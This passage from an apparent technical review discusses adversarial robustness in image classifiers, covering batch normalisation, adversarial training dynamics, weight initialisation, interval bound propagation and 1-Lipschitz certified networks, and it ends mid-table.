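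In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) had already proved that gradients stay bounded at any depth when the weights are random and orthogonal, the activations are linear and the batch has full rank. In their experiments, gradients exploded when the batch contained repeated images and so lacked full rank. Most of the batches they drew from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 had full rank.

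The extension to ReLU is also rather artificial. It adds 2 to every normalised value, which keeps all the values positive, so the network behaves as if it had no ReLUs. The theorem also applies to normalisation with statistics from the batch under attack, whereas deployed networks normally use stored statistics. Using stored statistics may not always help. In the example with two units, storing the column lengths of the rank-deficient batch would not remove the doubling.

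The experiments by Soleymani and colleagues concern a looser version of the idea. They treat a single image as the matrix, with its rows and columns of pixels, and point out that most images are close to low rank in this sense. They compared four kinds of random noise with equal energy:

- independent noise in every pixel, which raises the rank of the image;
- a random offset for each row;
- a random offset for each column;
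- noise that changes only the singular values of the image, which leaves its row and column spaces unchanged.

The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. As predicted, noise in the singular values generally did the least damage to accuracy, confidence and margins.

But rank doesn't easily explain the effect of the row and column offsets. In the paper's measurements, they often left an image's rank about the same or reduced it, yet they did far more damage than the singular-value noise. A simpler explanation may be that singular-value noise preserves more of the picture. On MNIST, for example, it can't alter the blank rows and columns around a digit.

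On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they also tested matching networks without batch normalisation. The normalised networks often stayed accurate at low noise levels and then lost accuracy sharply, while the others declined more gradually. This is consistent with the theory, but it also means batch normalisation did little harm when the noise was small. All the perturbations were random, so the experiments do not measure adversarial robustness. The theorem also concerns only the rank of a batch, which is different from the rank of an image.

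### Stored statistics as a rival explanation

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to the means and variances that batch normalisation stores. A network collects these from clean training images, but an attack shifts the signals inside the network, so the stored values no longer match them. To test this, they normalised attacked images with the statistics of the attacked test batch and left all the weights unchanged. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 23 to 47 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 92 to 87 per cent. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network improved from 4 to 19 per cent under attack. A 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 improved much less, from 54 to 58 per cent.

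This test is limited because it assumes that the whole batch is under attack. If an attacker submits one altered image among 127 clean ones, the batch statistics hardly change, so recomputing them should help much less. Computing the statistics from the test batch also changes the network, so an attack designed for the original network may not be the best one against the changed one.

The explanation also predicts that layers without stored statistics should be safer. Awais and colleagues found some support for this under PGD, where their CIFAR-10 network reached 30 per cent accuracy with layer normalisation and 39 per cent with Fixup, compared with 24 per cent with batch normalisation. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, Fixup reached 18 per cent and batch normalisation 24 per cent. The results of Benz and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the explanation, since layer, group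 and instance normalisation store no statistics but still reduced robustness in all their experiments.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, tested the stored statistics more directly. They took a normally trained 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and used adversarial images to update only its stored means and variances. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, stayed below 1 per cent, so wrong statistics cannot be the main reason this network was vulnerable.

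The normalisation layers can nevertheless make a network more robust if their parameters change too. When Walter and colleagues also trained $\gamma$ and $\beta$, only 0.15 per cent of the network's parameters, on adversarial images, robust accuracy rose to 29.5 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 96 to 70 per cent. Adversarial training of the whole network gave 41.6 per cent robust accuracy and 82 per cent clean accuracy.

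The scaling factors $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$ became smaller on average, which suggests that the layers had partly suppressed some of the fragile features. But when Walter and colleagues trained only the normalisation layers from scratch and left all the other weights at their random starting values, robust accuracy was just 2 per cent.

### Adversarial training with and without normalisation

When a network trained only on adversarial images, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy, perhaps because such training already discourages fragile features. When training mixes clean and adversarial images, the two groups have different statistics, and sharing one set of normalisation layers can reduce robustness. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) avoided this loss by giving each group its own normalisation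 layers, and suggested group normalisation as an alternative. In a 2025 workshop paper, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar study how the method of optimising these layers during adversarial pre-training affects the result.

Removing the batch normalisation layers altogether can work even better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without them. Its clean accuracy was 74.1 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for adversarial training with batch normalisation, and its accuracy under PGD attacks was 23.6 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent.

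## Trainability when the training itself is adversarial

Adversarial training turns the supposed trade-off around, because a network that can't be optimised on attacked images never becomes robust. Instead of fitting the original images, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

For each image $x_i$, the inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed images. Training this way can fail even in networks that train easily on unchanged images.

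### How far an attack can move a random network

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) studies the early stage of adversarial training with mean-field theory, the kind of infinite-width calculation behind critical initialisation. The network has $L$ trainable ReLU layers of width $N$, whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. One fixed random matrix connects the $d$ inputs to the first trainable layer, and another connects the last trainable layer to the $K$ outputs.

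They define the adversarial loss as the furthest that an attacker can move the output,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(x)=\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\eta)-f(x)\rVert_q ,$$

and train the network on the sum of this and the ordinary loss. This differs from the min-max objective above, but it is easier to analyse.

Let $\omega=\sigma_w^2/2$ for a plain network and $\omega=1+\sigma_w^2/2$ for one with skip connections. At any fixed input of a very wide network, the entries of the input-output Jacobian are independent Gaussians with variance $\omega^L/d$. From this, Kumano and colleagues derive the bound

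$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(x)\le\varepsilon\,\beta\,\omega^{L/2}.$$

The constant $\beta$ depends on the two norms. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ and the loss depends only on the output that changes most, $\beta=\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which is about 22 for 784 pixels. If both norms are Euclidean, $\beta=1+\sqrt{K/d}$, which is about 1.1 for 784 pixels and 10 outputs. A plain network with critical initialisation has $\omega=1$, so the bound does not depend on depth.

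The proof treats the most sensitive input as if it were typical, but the result of Dirksen and colleagues implies that the error should be small. In random networks with three layers of width 40,000, the measured losses were close to the bounds. With Euclidean norms, the losses exceeded the bound in deeper networks, which the paper attributes to finite width.

### Why deep, narrow networks fail

To follow training, Kumano and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with its upper bound and write $\omega$ in terms of the average squared weight. At critical initialisation, the gradient of the bound with respect to a weight $W$ is then $\varepsilon\beta W/(2N)$. Each training step therefore pulls every weight towards zero, much as weight decay does. The paper gives

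$$\sigma_w^2(t)=\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{2N}\,t\Big)\,\sigma_w^2(0),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. (The gradient actually implies twice this rate, since the variance depends on the square of the weights, but the argument works either way.) The formula assumes that the weights stay independent and Gaussian, and that the ordinary loss doesn't change their variance on average.

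Between the last layer and the first, the mean squared gradient of a plain network changes by a factor of $\omega^L$. This factor is one at the start and falls as the weights shrink. If training needs it to stay above some threshold $m$, training fails once

$$t\ge\frac{2N\,(1-m^{1/L})}{\varepsilon\beta}.$$

In deep networks this limit is roughly proportional to $N/L$. With $m=0.0001$, 784 pixels and an attack size of 0.1, a 20-layer network reaches it at $t=85$ with width 256 and at $t=169$ with width 512. Critical initialisation therefore protects the gradients only for a limited time.

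With skip connections the factor is $(1+\sigma_w^2/2)^L$, which can't fall below one. The gradients can still explode, but shrinking weights make that less likely. The starting weights should therefore be small. Over 20 layers the factor is 1.1 for $\sigma_w^2=0.01$, but about a million for He's $\sigma_w^2=2$. Kumano and colleagues also prove, under the same assumptions, that adversarial training can shrink overly large weights until a residual network becomes trainable. They could not test this because of numerical errors in such networks.

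Their experiments on MNIST agree with the general pattern. Ordinary training reached high training accuracy at every width and depth they tried. Adversarial training failed only in deep, narrow networks without skip connections. At 20 layers, for example, a plain network of width 256 failed and one of width 512 succeeded. The boundary between success and failure roughly followed the formula's curve for $t=160$, but the theory doesn't predict that value. (The paper gives the attack size as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another. For 20 layers, the curve puts the boundary at a width of about 480 for 0.1 and 1,450 for 0.3, so 0.1 is probably right.)

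It is less clear that vanishing gradients caused the failures. In the runs that tested the variance formula, the variance fell by less than 0.1 per cent, whereas a 20-layer network reaches the threshold only after a fall of 37 per cent. The threshold is also strict, because it corresponds to a 10,000-fold reduction, far less shrinkage than in the 22-layer network that He and colleagues trained. Each run ended when training accuracy had not improved for 200 steps, so some of the failed networks may only have been slow to train.

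Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found another possible cause in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. During the first 2,000 training steps of residual networks on CIFAR-10, larger attacks led to smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their random starting values more slowly. For a linear classifier, they prove that the best weights are zero if the attack is large enough, because the attacker can outweigh anything the image contributes to the scores. Random starting weights are usually close to zero, so a deep network may start near a similar point that is hard to leave.

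In ReLU networks, adversarial training also tends to switch units off, since a unit that is off doesn't respond to perturbations. If all the units in one layer are off for every training image, the output is constant and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks under large attacks. Extra layers presumably make it more likely, and skip connections should help because signals and gradients can bypass a dead layer. Dead layers would produce the same pattern of failures without any gradual decline in the weights.

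### Depth, width and capacity

Kumano and colleagues also argue that adversarial training reduces a plain network's capacity, meaning its ability to represent complicated functions. For each output and without constants, they estimate the capacity after training time $t$ as

$$L-\frac{t\,L^2}{N}.$$

With 20 layers and $t=10$, the capacity falls from 20 to 12 at width 500, but only to 18 at width 2,000. Greater depth therefore raises the initial capacity but makes capacity decline faster, while greater width slows the decline. They recommend keeping $L^2/N$ constant, so doubling the depth would require four times the width.

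However, their measure of capacity, the Fisher–Rao norm, depends on the scale of the scores. On one input $x$ it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2 ,$$

where $i$ runs over all the trainable weights. In a ReLU network without biases, the inner sum is exactly $L f_k(x)$, because the output is proportional to the weights of each layer. The norm is therefore $L^2\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$. (The paper's estimate starts at $L$ per output instead of $L^2$ because it leaves out the products of different weights' contributions.) So at a fixed depth, a lower norm only means smaller scores, which don't limit what the network can classify.

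Measurements of robust accuracy give better evidence that width matters. Kumano and colleagues adversarially trained fully connected networks with skip connections for 200 epochs, then tested them with AutoAttack perturbations of size 0.1. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Width | MNIST, 5 layers | MNIST, 20 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 5 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers |
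|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| 250 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| 500 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| 1,000 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 67.9 | 66.8 |

Width made a very large difference and depth a small one. On MNIST, a network with 5 layers of width 1,000 was 16 percentage points more accurate under attack than one with 20 layers of width 500, although both have the same number of trainable weights. At width 125, the networks did about as well as guessing, even though their skip connections kept the gradients from vanishing. Preventing vanishing gradients is therefore not enough for adversarial training to produce a robust network.

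### Risk, trainability and expressivity

An appendix to the same paper considers a very wide network with many inputs, independent Gaussian weights and no biases. It argues that it is impossible to reduce the upper bound on this network's adversarial loss while keeping the network both trainable and expressive.

If the entries of the input matrix have variance $1/d^2$ instead of $1/d$, $\beta$ for an attack on every pixel falls from $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or from 22 to 0.8 for 784 pixels. But the variance of each output is then $\omega^L\lVert x\rVert^2/d^2$. At critical initialisation this is at most $1/d$ if the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so with many pixels the output is close to zero for every image. Kumano and colleagues conclude that the network loses information about the input and that training fails. They say that dividing the variance in the trainable layers or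 the output matrix by another factor of $N$ has the same effect.

This is the closest any of these papers comes to a formal trade-off, but it is an argument from three examples, not a theorem. All three examples change only the scale of the weights, so orthogonal weights, for instance, could behave differently. The argument also describes the network before its first training step and doesn't use the formula for shrinking weights. The claim that training must fail rests on earlier work on signal propagation, and the argument sets no limit on the robustness of a trained network.

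A more basic objection is that, as with LeCun and He initialisation, this rescaling doesn't move the decision boundary. Another formula in the paper makes this clear. Consider a network with one output and an input of length $\sqrt d$. If the attack is too small to switch any ReLU, a single gradient step that changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ flips the sign of the output with probability

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d\,s}{\pi}}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\omega^L}{\omega^L+\tfrac12\sigma_b^2\,(1+\omega+\dots+\omega^{L-1})},$$

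where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The number $s$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the input and not from the biases. Without biases $s=1$, and the weight variance and depth drop out, as in the earlier estimate for random networks. With 784 inputs, a change of 0.03 per pixel then succeeds half the time.

With random biases there is a trade-off. The next table gives the probability of success in per cent, using the same attack and $\sigma_b^2=0.01$, the value in the paper's experiments.

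| Initialisation | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| He | 49 | 48 |
| LeCun | 16 | 0.5 |

In the 20-layer LeCun network, the biases account for 99.99 per cent of the score's variance, so the score has the same sign for nearly every input. The network resists attacks because its output hardly depends on the input. The standard rules start the biases at zero, which removes this difference between He and LeCun initialisation.

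### Starting from robust weights

Adversarial training can also start from weights already trained against smaller attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tried to train networks against unusually large attacks. From random weights, the loss on attacked training images stayed high when the attack size was above about 0.35 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. When they started instead from networks adversarially trained at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, five more epochs at the larger size brought the loss down.

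The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with PGD as the attack. The rows with a single training size are the usual baselines.

| Dataset | Attack size in training | Clean | At 0.3 (MNIST) or 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | At 0.4 or 16/255 | At 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98 | 91 | 15 | – |
| MNIST | 0.3, then 0.4 | 98 | 94 | 90 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
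| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

The gain came with no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST but a large loss on CIFAR-10, where the 16 per cent accuracy at the largest size is not much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Initialising the network with weights from ordinary training did not work, so it was not enough for the network to have already learned the task.

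Shaeiri and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. For large attacks, the curve was not convex from random starting weights but was close to convex from robust ones. This only suggests an explanation, because gradient descent doesn't have to follow a straight line.

Robust starting weights may not be necessary on MNIST. Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional network from random weights at an attack size of 0.4, and it reached 91 per cent accuracy under PGD. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, while Shaeiri and colleagues had tried several optimisers and learning rates, but no rate below 0.001. Learning rates that were too high could therefore partly explain the failures from random weights.

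The 90 per cent for MNIST may also be too high. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' network from 91 to 80 per cent. Shaeiri and colleagues tried many other attacks on their network for perturbations of size 0.4, with little effect, but their network for size 0.5 shows that PGD can greatly overestimate robustness. At that size an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, yet accuracy under the original PGD attack was 80 per cent. PGD with smaller steps reduced it to 30 per cent, and a version that followed the actual gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14 and 20 per cent.

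### Raising the attack size gradually

A network can also build up its robustness within a single training run. Shaeiri and colleagues increased the attack size on MNIST from zero by 0.01 per epoch and reached 91 per cent accuracy at 0.4, but none of their schedules worked on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues had more success on CIFAR-10 with a final size of 8/255. In a VGG network, increasing the attack size linearly raised clean accuracy from 71.8 to 76.4 per cent and left robust accuracy about the same. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses half the attack size in the first epochs, also to help the network move away from its starting weights.

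Later work mostly concerns pretrained networks, which learn from a large dataset before training on a new task. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary and adversarial pretraining, each followed by adversarial training on the new task. Adversarial pretraining gave better robustness in every comparison, and it mattered most for methods that adjust only a small part of the network. With ordinary pretraining, none of these methods exceeded 20 per cent robust accuracy on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs.

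When a pretrained network is adapted to a new task, it gets a new last layer, which normally starts from random weights. Hua and colleagues first trained this layer alone on adversarial images, with the robust pretrained layers frozen, and then trained the rest. Averaged over five datasets, this raised clean accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and robust accuracy by 2.4.

Few public models have had adversarial pretraining, however, so *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary pretrained weights and fine-tunes all of them. With a fixed attack size of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5 per cent until about epoch 10 on Caltech, epoch 25 on a dataset of car models and past epoch 30 on one of aircraft. Final accuracy tended to be worse when this delay was longer. The team then tried starting without attacks and increasing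 the attack size linearly to its target.

The table compares the two methods on some of the networks tested. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255, both in per cent. Swin and ViT are vision transformers, and CLIP is a model pretrained on a large set of captioned images.

| Network and task | Fixed attack size | Rising attack size |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
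| CLIP ViT, cars | 4.9 / 3.0 | 86.7 / 58.6 |
| Swin, Caltech | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
| ViT, dog breeds | 56.4 / 20.0 | 70.7 / 15.7 |

In the first two rows, training from the same ordinary weights failed at a fixed attack size but worked well with a rising one, so a robust starting point isn't essential. In the last two rows, where training at a fixed size already worked, the rising schedule improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

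## Networks trained for provable robustness

Adversarial training can start from ordinary weights if the attack strengthens gradually, but the resulting network has been tested only against particular attacks. Certified training aims to prove robustness. One approach trains on a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, and another builds the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. He initialisation suits neither approach, because it makes the bounds explode in the first, and the constraint in the second can cancel the scale of the weights. An initialisation that makes training easy for one objective may therefore be a bad choice for another.

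### How interval bound propagation works

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, follows a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The set is a box that contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. A box has a centre $c$ and a vector $r$ of radii, one for each coordinate. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ turns the box into a slanted shape, which IBP encloses in a new box with

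$$c' = Wc,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. At the output, IBP calculates a lower bound on how far the correct class's score leads each of the others. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

During training, the cross-entropy loss uses these lower bounds in place of the actual leads. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss under any allowed attack and takes little more time to compute than the ordinary loss.

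The bounds can be very loose because IBP treats the coordinates of a box as if they could vary separately. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1.

### How much the box widens at each layer

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how this looseness builds up when the weights are random. The width of an interval in the next layer is a sum over $n$ inputs, each of which contributes its own width times the absolute value of a weight. The average width therefore grows by a factor of $n\,\mathbb{E}|w|$. The ReLU then halves it. Since the weights are symmetric around zero, an interval is as likely to have its centre at $c$ as at $-c$, and after the ReLU the widths of those two intervals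 add up to the width of one of them before it. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, each layer multiplies the average width by

$$\frac n2\,\mathbb{E}|w|=\frac{n\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

He initialisation has $\sigma=\sqrt{2/n}$, so the factor is $\sqrt{n/\pi}$. At width 1,000 this is about 18, and six such layers make the box about 32 million times wider. LeCun initialisation gives a factor of 12.6 at the same width. Orthogonal weights preserve Euclidean lengths, but the box still grows because its width depends on the absolute values of the weights. In the largest layer of a seven-layer convolutional network, with 32,768 inputs, Shi and colleagues measured a factor of 102 for He weights and 72 for orthogonal ones.

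To keep the average width of the bounds constant, the paper sets $\sigma=\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, a variance of $2\pi/n^2$. For layers of 1,000 units, this variance is 318 times smaller than He's. Each layer multiplies the mean squared value of an ordinary signal by $\pi/n$, so at this size it falls 318-fold per layer, compared with twofold under LeCun initialisation. A plain network with these weights would be much harder to train in the ordinary way.

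The smaller weights also don't make the untrained network easier to certify. In a ReLU network without biases, rescaling a layer multiplies the bounds and the scores by the same factor, so IBP certifies the same images before and after. The box widens relative to the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{n/\pi}$ per layer, whatever the weight variance. As with LeCun and He initialisation, only the loss and its gradients change. With He weights, the worst-case loss is initially very large and mostly reflects the width of the box, so it contains little information about the images.

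### What the new initialisation needed to work

Earlier methods dealt with the explosion through a long warm-up that slowly raises $\varepsilon$ from 0. One of them, CROWN-IBP, combines IBP with tighter bounds during this phase. A version for CIFAR-10 used 2,000 epochs, 900 of them for the warm-up.

Shi and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up also strengthened the tendency of IBP training to switch ReLUs off. This tendency arises because a ReLU that is off for the whole box has an output of exactly zero, with no width. In a seven-layer network without batch normalisation, 91 per cent of the units ended up permanently off for a typical box. With batch normalisation after every layer, the figure was 76 per cent. Liu and colleagues observed a similar tendency in adversarial training.

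Besides the smaller starting weights and full batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues added two penalties to the loss during the warm-up. One applies when the average box in a layer is more than twice as wide as the input box. The other discourages an imbalance between units that are always on and units that are always off. Both fade to zero as $\varepsilon$ reaches its target.

The table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10 after 160 epochs of training, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. Verified error is the percentage of test images for which IBP cannot prove that the prediction is correct under every allowed perturbation.

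| Batch normalisation | New starting weights | Penalties | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 57.1 | 69.4 |
| every layer | no | no | 53.8 | 67.0 |
| every layer | yes | no | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| every layer | no | yes | 52.5 | 66.3 |
| every layer | yes | yes | 51.7 | 65.6 |

On their own, the new starting weights slightly increased the verified error. Shi and colleagues suggest that the shrinking signals hurt the early warm-up, when $\varepsilon$ is small and certified training is still close to ordinary training. Together with the penalties, the new weights reduced the verified error by 0.8 percentage points. Replacing PyTorch's default initialisation with He initialisation, which has larger weights, raised the verified error of the plain method from 67.0 to 68.1 per cent.

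Batch normalisation made a larger difference, and it improved robustness here, although it reduces robustness after ordinary training. It also removes much of the new initialisation's effect, since a normalised layer cancels the scale of its weights. The initialisation may then mostly affect the speed of learning. These networks were trained with Adam, which changes each weight by a similar amount whatever its size, so small weights change proportionally more. Shi and colleagues measured narrower boxes with the new weights at the start of training, but most of the difference disappeared within a few epochs.

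The full method took 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 58 processor-hours for the 2,000-epoch version of CROWN-IBP, which had a verified error of 66.6 per cent. On the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset, the new method reached a verified error of 82.4 per cent in 80 epochs, compared with 84.1 per cent for an earlier result that took 800. But little of the time saved came from the starting weights, since plain IBP with full batch normalisation took even less time over the same 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, with a verified error only 1.4 points higher.

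### When ordinary starting weights are good enough

IBP training can provably succeed from ordinary random weights if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied a two-layer ReLU network with standard Gaussian initial weights in the first layer and fixed output weights. They proved that if the network is very wide, gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches zero training error with high probability, where the error counts every training image that IBP cannot certify. Other proofs about lazy training also require very wide networks.

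The theorem also limits $\varepsilon$, and above that limit it gives no guarantee, however wide the network is. Doubling the number of training images reduces the limit at least eightfold.

A large $\varepsilon$ causes problems even in the first layer. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the input to a hidden unit has a standard deviation of at most 28. The radius of its interval is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of 784 absolute weights, or about $626\,\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the radius is 63, so for almost every unit IBP cannot determine whether the ReLU is on or off. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ the radius is 0.6, and IBP training is close to ordinary training.

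### Tight bounds have to be learned

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the accuracy of a box separately from its width. They define tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP produces. A tightness of 1 means that IBP produces the smallest possible box.

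In a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, the smallest box has radii $|W_2W_1|\,r$ and the IBP box has radii $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$. Each entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $m$ products, where $m$ is the width of the hidden layer. With random signs, most of this sum cancels and its typical size grows like $\sqrt m$. IBP takes absolute values first, so its sum grows like $m$. For Gaussian weights the ratio is about

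$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}},$$

which is 0.056 at width 500. With more layers, tightness falls exponentially. A six-layer linear network of width 500 has a tightness of at most 0.056 cubed, or 0.00018. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in random ReLU networks, where a two-layer network of large width is about $\sqrt2$ times as tight as a linear one.

The variance of the weights cancels in this ratio. Mao and colleagues point out that the initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore keeps the boxes at a constant size but does not make them tighter. Training has to tighten them by arranging the signs of the weights so that fewer terms cancel. A two-layer linear network is perfectly tight only if all the paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and no zero weights, only 1,999 of the million signs in the product matrix can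 then be chosen freely, which severely restricts what the network can compute.

Under fairly restrictive assumptions, Mao and colleagues proved that IBP training increases tightness in linear networks. Their experiments with ReLU networks show the size of the increase and its drawbacks. The next table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, in per cent except for tightness. SABR passes a smaller box, placed around an adversarial example, through the network. The certified accuracies come from a verifier more precise than IBP.

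| Training | Size of change | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

IBP training made the bounds nearly exact, while adversarial training with PGD left them extremely loose. But for changes of up to 2/255, SABR certified more images than IBP, although its bounds were less than a quarter as tight, and was 12.6 points more accurate on clean images. The extra tightness of the IBP network restricted it more than certification required.

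Each added layer makes IBP's starting bounds looser, so training has to restrict the weights more to compensate. In experiments with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Extra width loosens the bounds less than extra depth does, and it usually helped a little on test images. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8 to 63.3 per cent, although one of the IBP networks became slightly worse.

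### Signal decay in 1-Lipschitz networks

Another way to prove robustness is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that it never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, and a margin of $m(x)$ guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a distance of $m(x)/\sqrt2$ from $x$. This method doesn't propagate a box whose size could explode, but the signal may shrink as it passes through the layers.

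Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, analysed this for a common design, the almost-orthogonal layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $W$, and the layer multiplies its input by

$$\overline W=WS^{-1/2},\qquad S_{ii}=\sum_j\big|W^\top W\big|_{ij},$$

where $S$ is diagonal. Dividing by $S^{1/2}$ ensures that no direction is stretched. It also cancels the scale of $W$, because doubling $W$ quadruples $S$ and leaves $\overline W$ unchanged. LeCun and He weights with the same random draw therefore give exactly the same layer, and no choice of variance can strengthen the signal.

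For a layer with $n$ inputs, $d$ outputs and independent Gaussian entries in $W$, the variance of an entry of $\overline W$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d+(n-1)\sqrt{2d/\pi}}.$$

With ReLU and equal widths, the mean squared signal at least halves at every layer. The formula implies that it decays much faster in wide networks, falling 52-fold per layer at width 1,000. A random orthogonal matrix followed by a ReLU would only halve it. So most of the loss comes from how this design enforces the constraint on a random matrix, and only a small part comes from the ReLU.

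Random biases can bring the forward signal back to a normal size, but they don't restore information about the image or enlarge the gradients, which still vanish. Juston and colleagues note that the variance in the last layer of a deep network then depends almost entirely on the biases, much as in the random LeCun network with biases, whose output hardly depended on the input.

Deep 1-Lipschitz networks do not decay under every initialisation, although the paper concludes that they do. Its calculation assumes that the entries of $W$ are independent and random. If $W$ starts as the identity matrix, then $W^\top W$ is also the identity, $S$ has ones on its diagonal, and the layer passes its input through unchanged. After the first ReLU all signals are non-negative, so further ReLUs leave them unchanged. The analysis also leaves out skip connections, and the experiments only pass signals and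 gradients through untrained networks.

### Near-identity and random starts

Many 1-Lipschitz networks are initialised with weights close to the identity. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, compared such a network with an ordinary convolutional classifier. The two differed in their activation functions, pooling, normalisation and initial weights, among other things. Prach and Lampert report that initialisation and batch normalisation caused most of the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, especially in shorter training runs. Identity or near-identity weights helped certified accuracy, while high clean accuracy needed random weights, such as those from He or orthogonal initialisation.

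This is the most direct statement in the certified-training literature that the two goals call for different initial weights. However, the paper does not report separate measurements for the two initialisations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test results, in per cent, from a further experiment in which Prach and Lampert built a single 1-Lipschitz network that could do well at either goal. The network had orthogonal starting weights and no internal batch normalisation. They moved the normalisation into the loss, which divides the vector $s$ of class scores by $\operatorname{std}(s)+t$, where $\operatorname{std}(s)$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $t$ is a number chosen in advance. Certified accuracy is for changes to the input of Euclidean length up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

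| Value of $t$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
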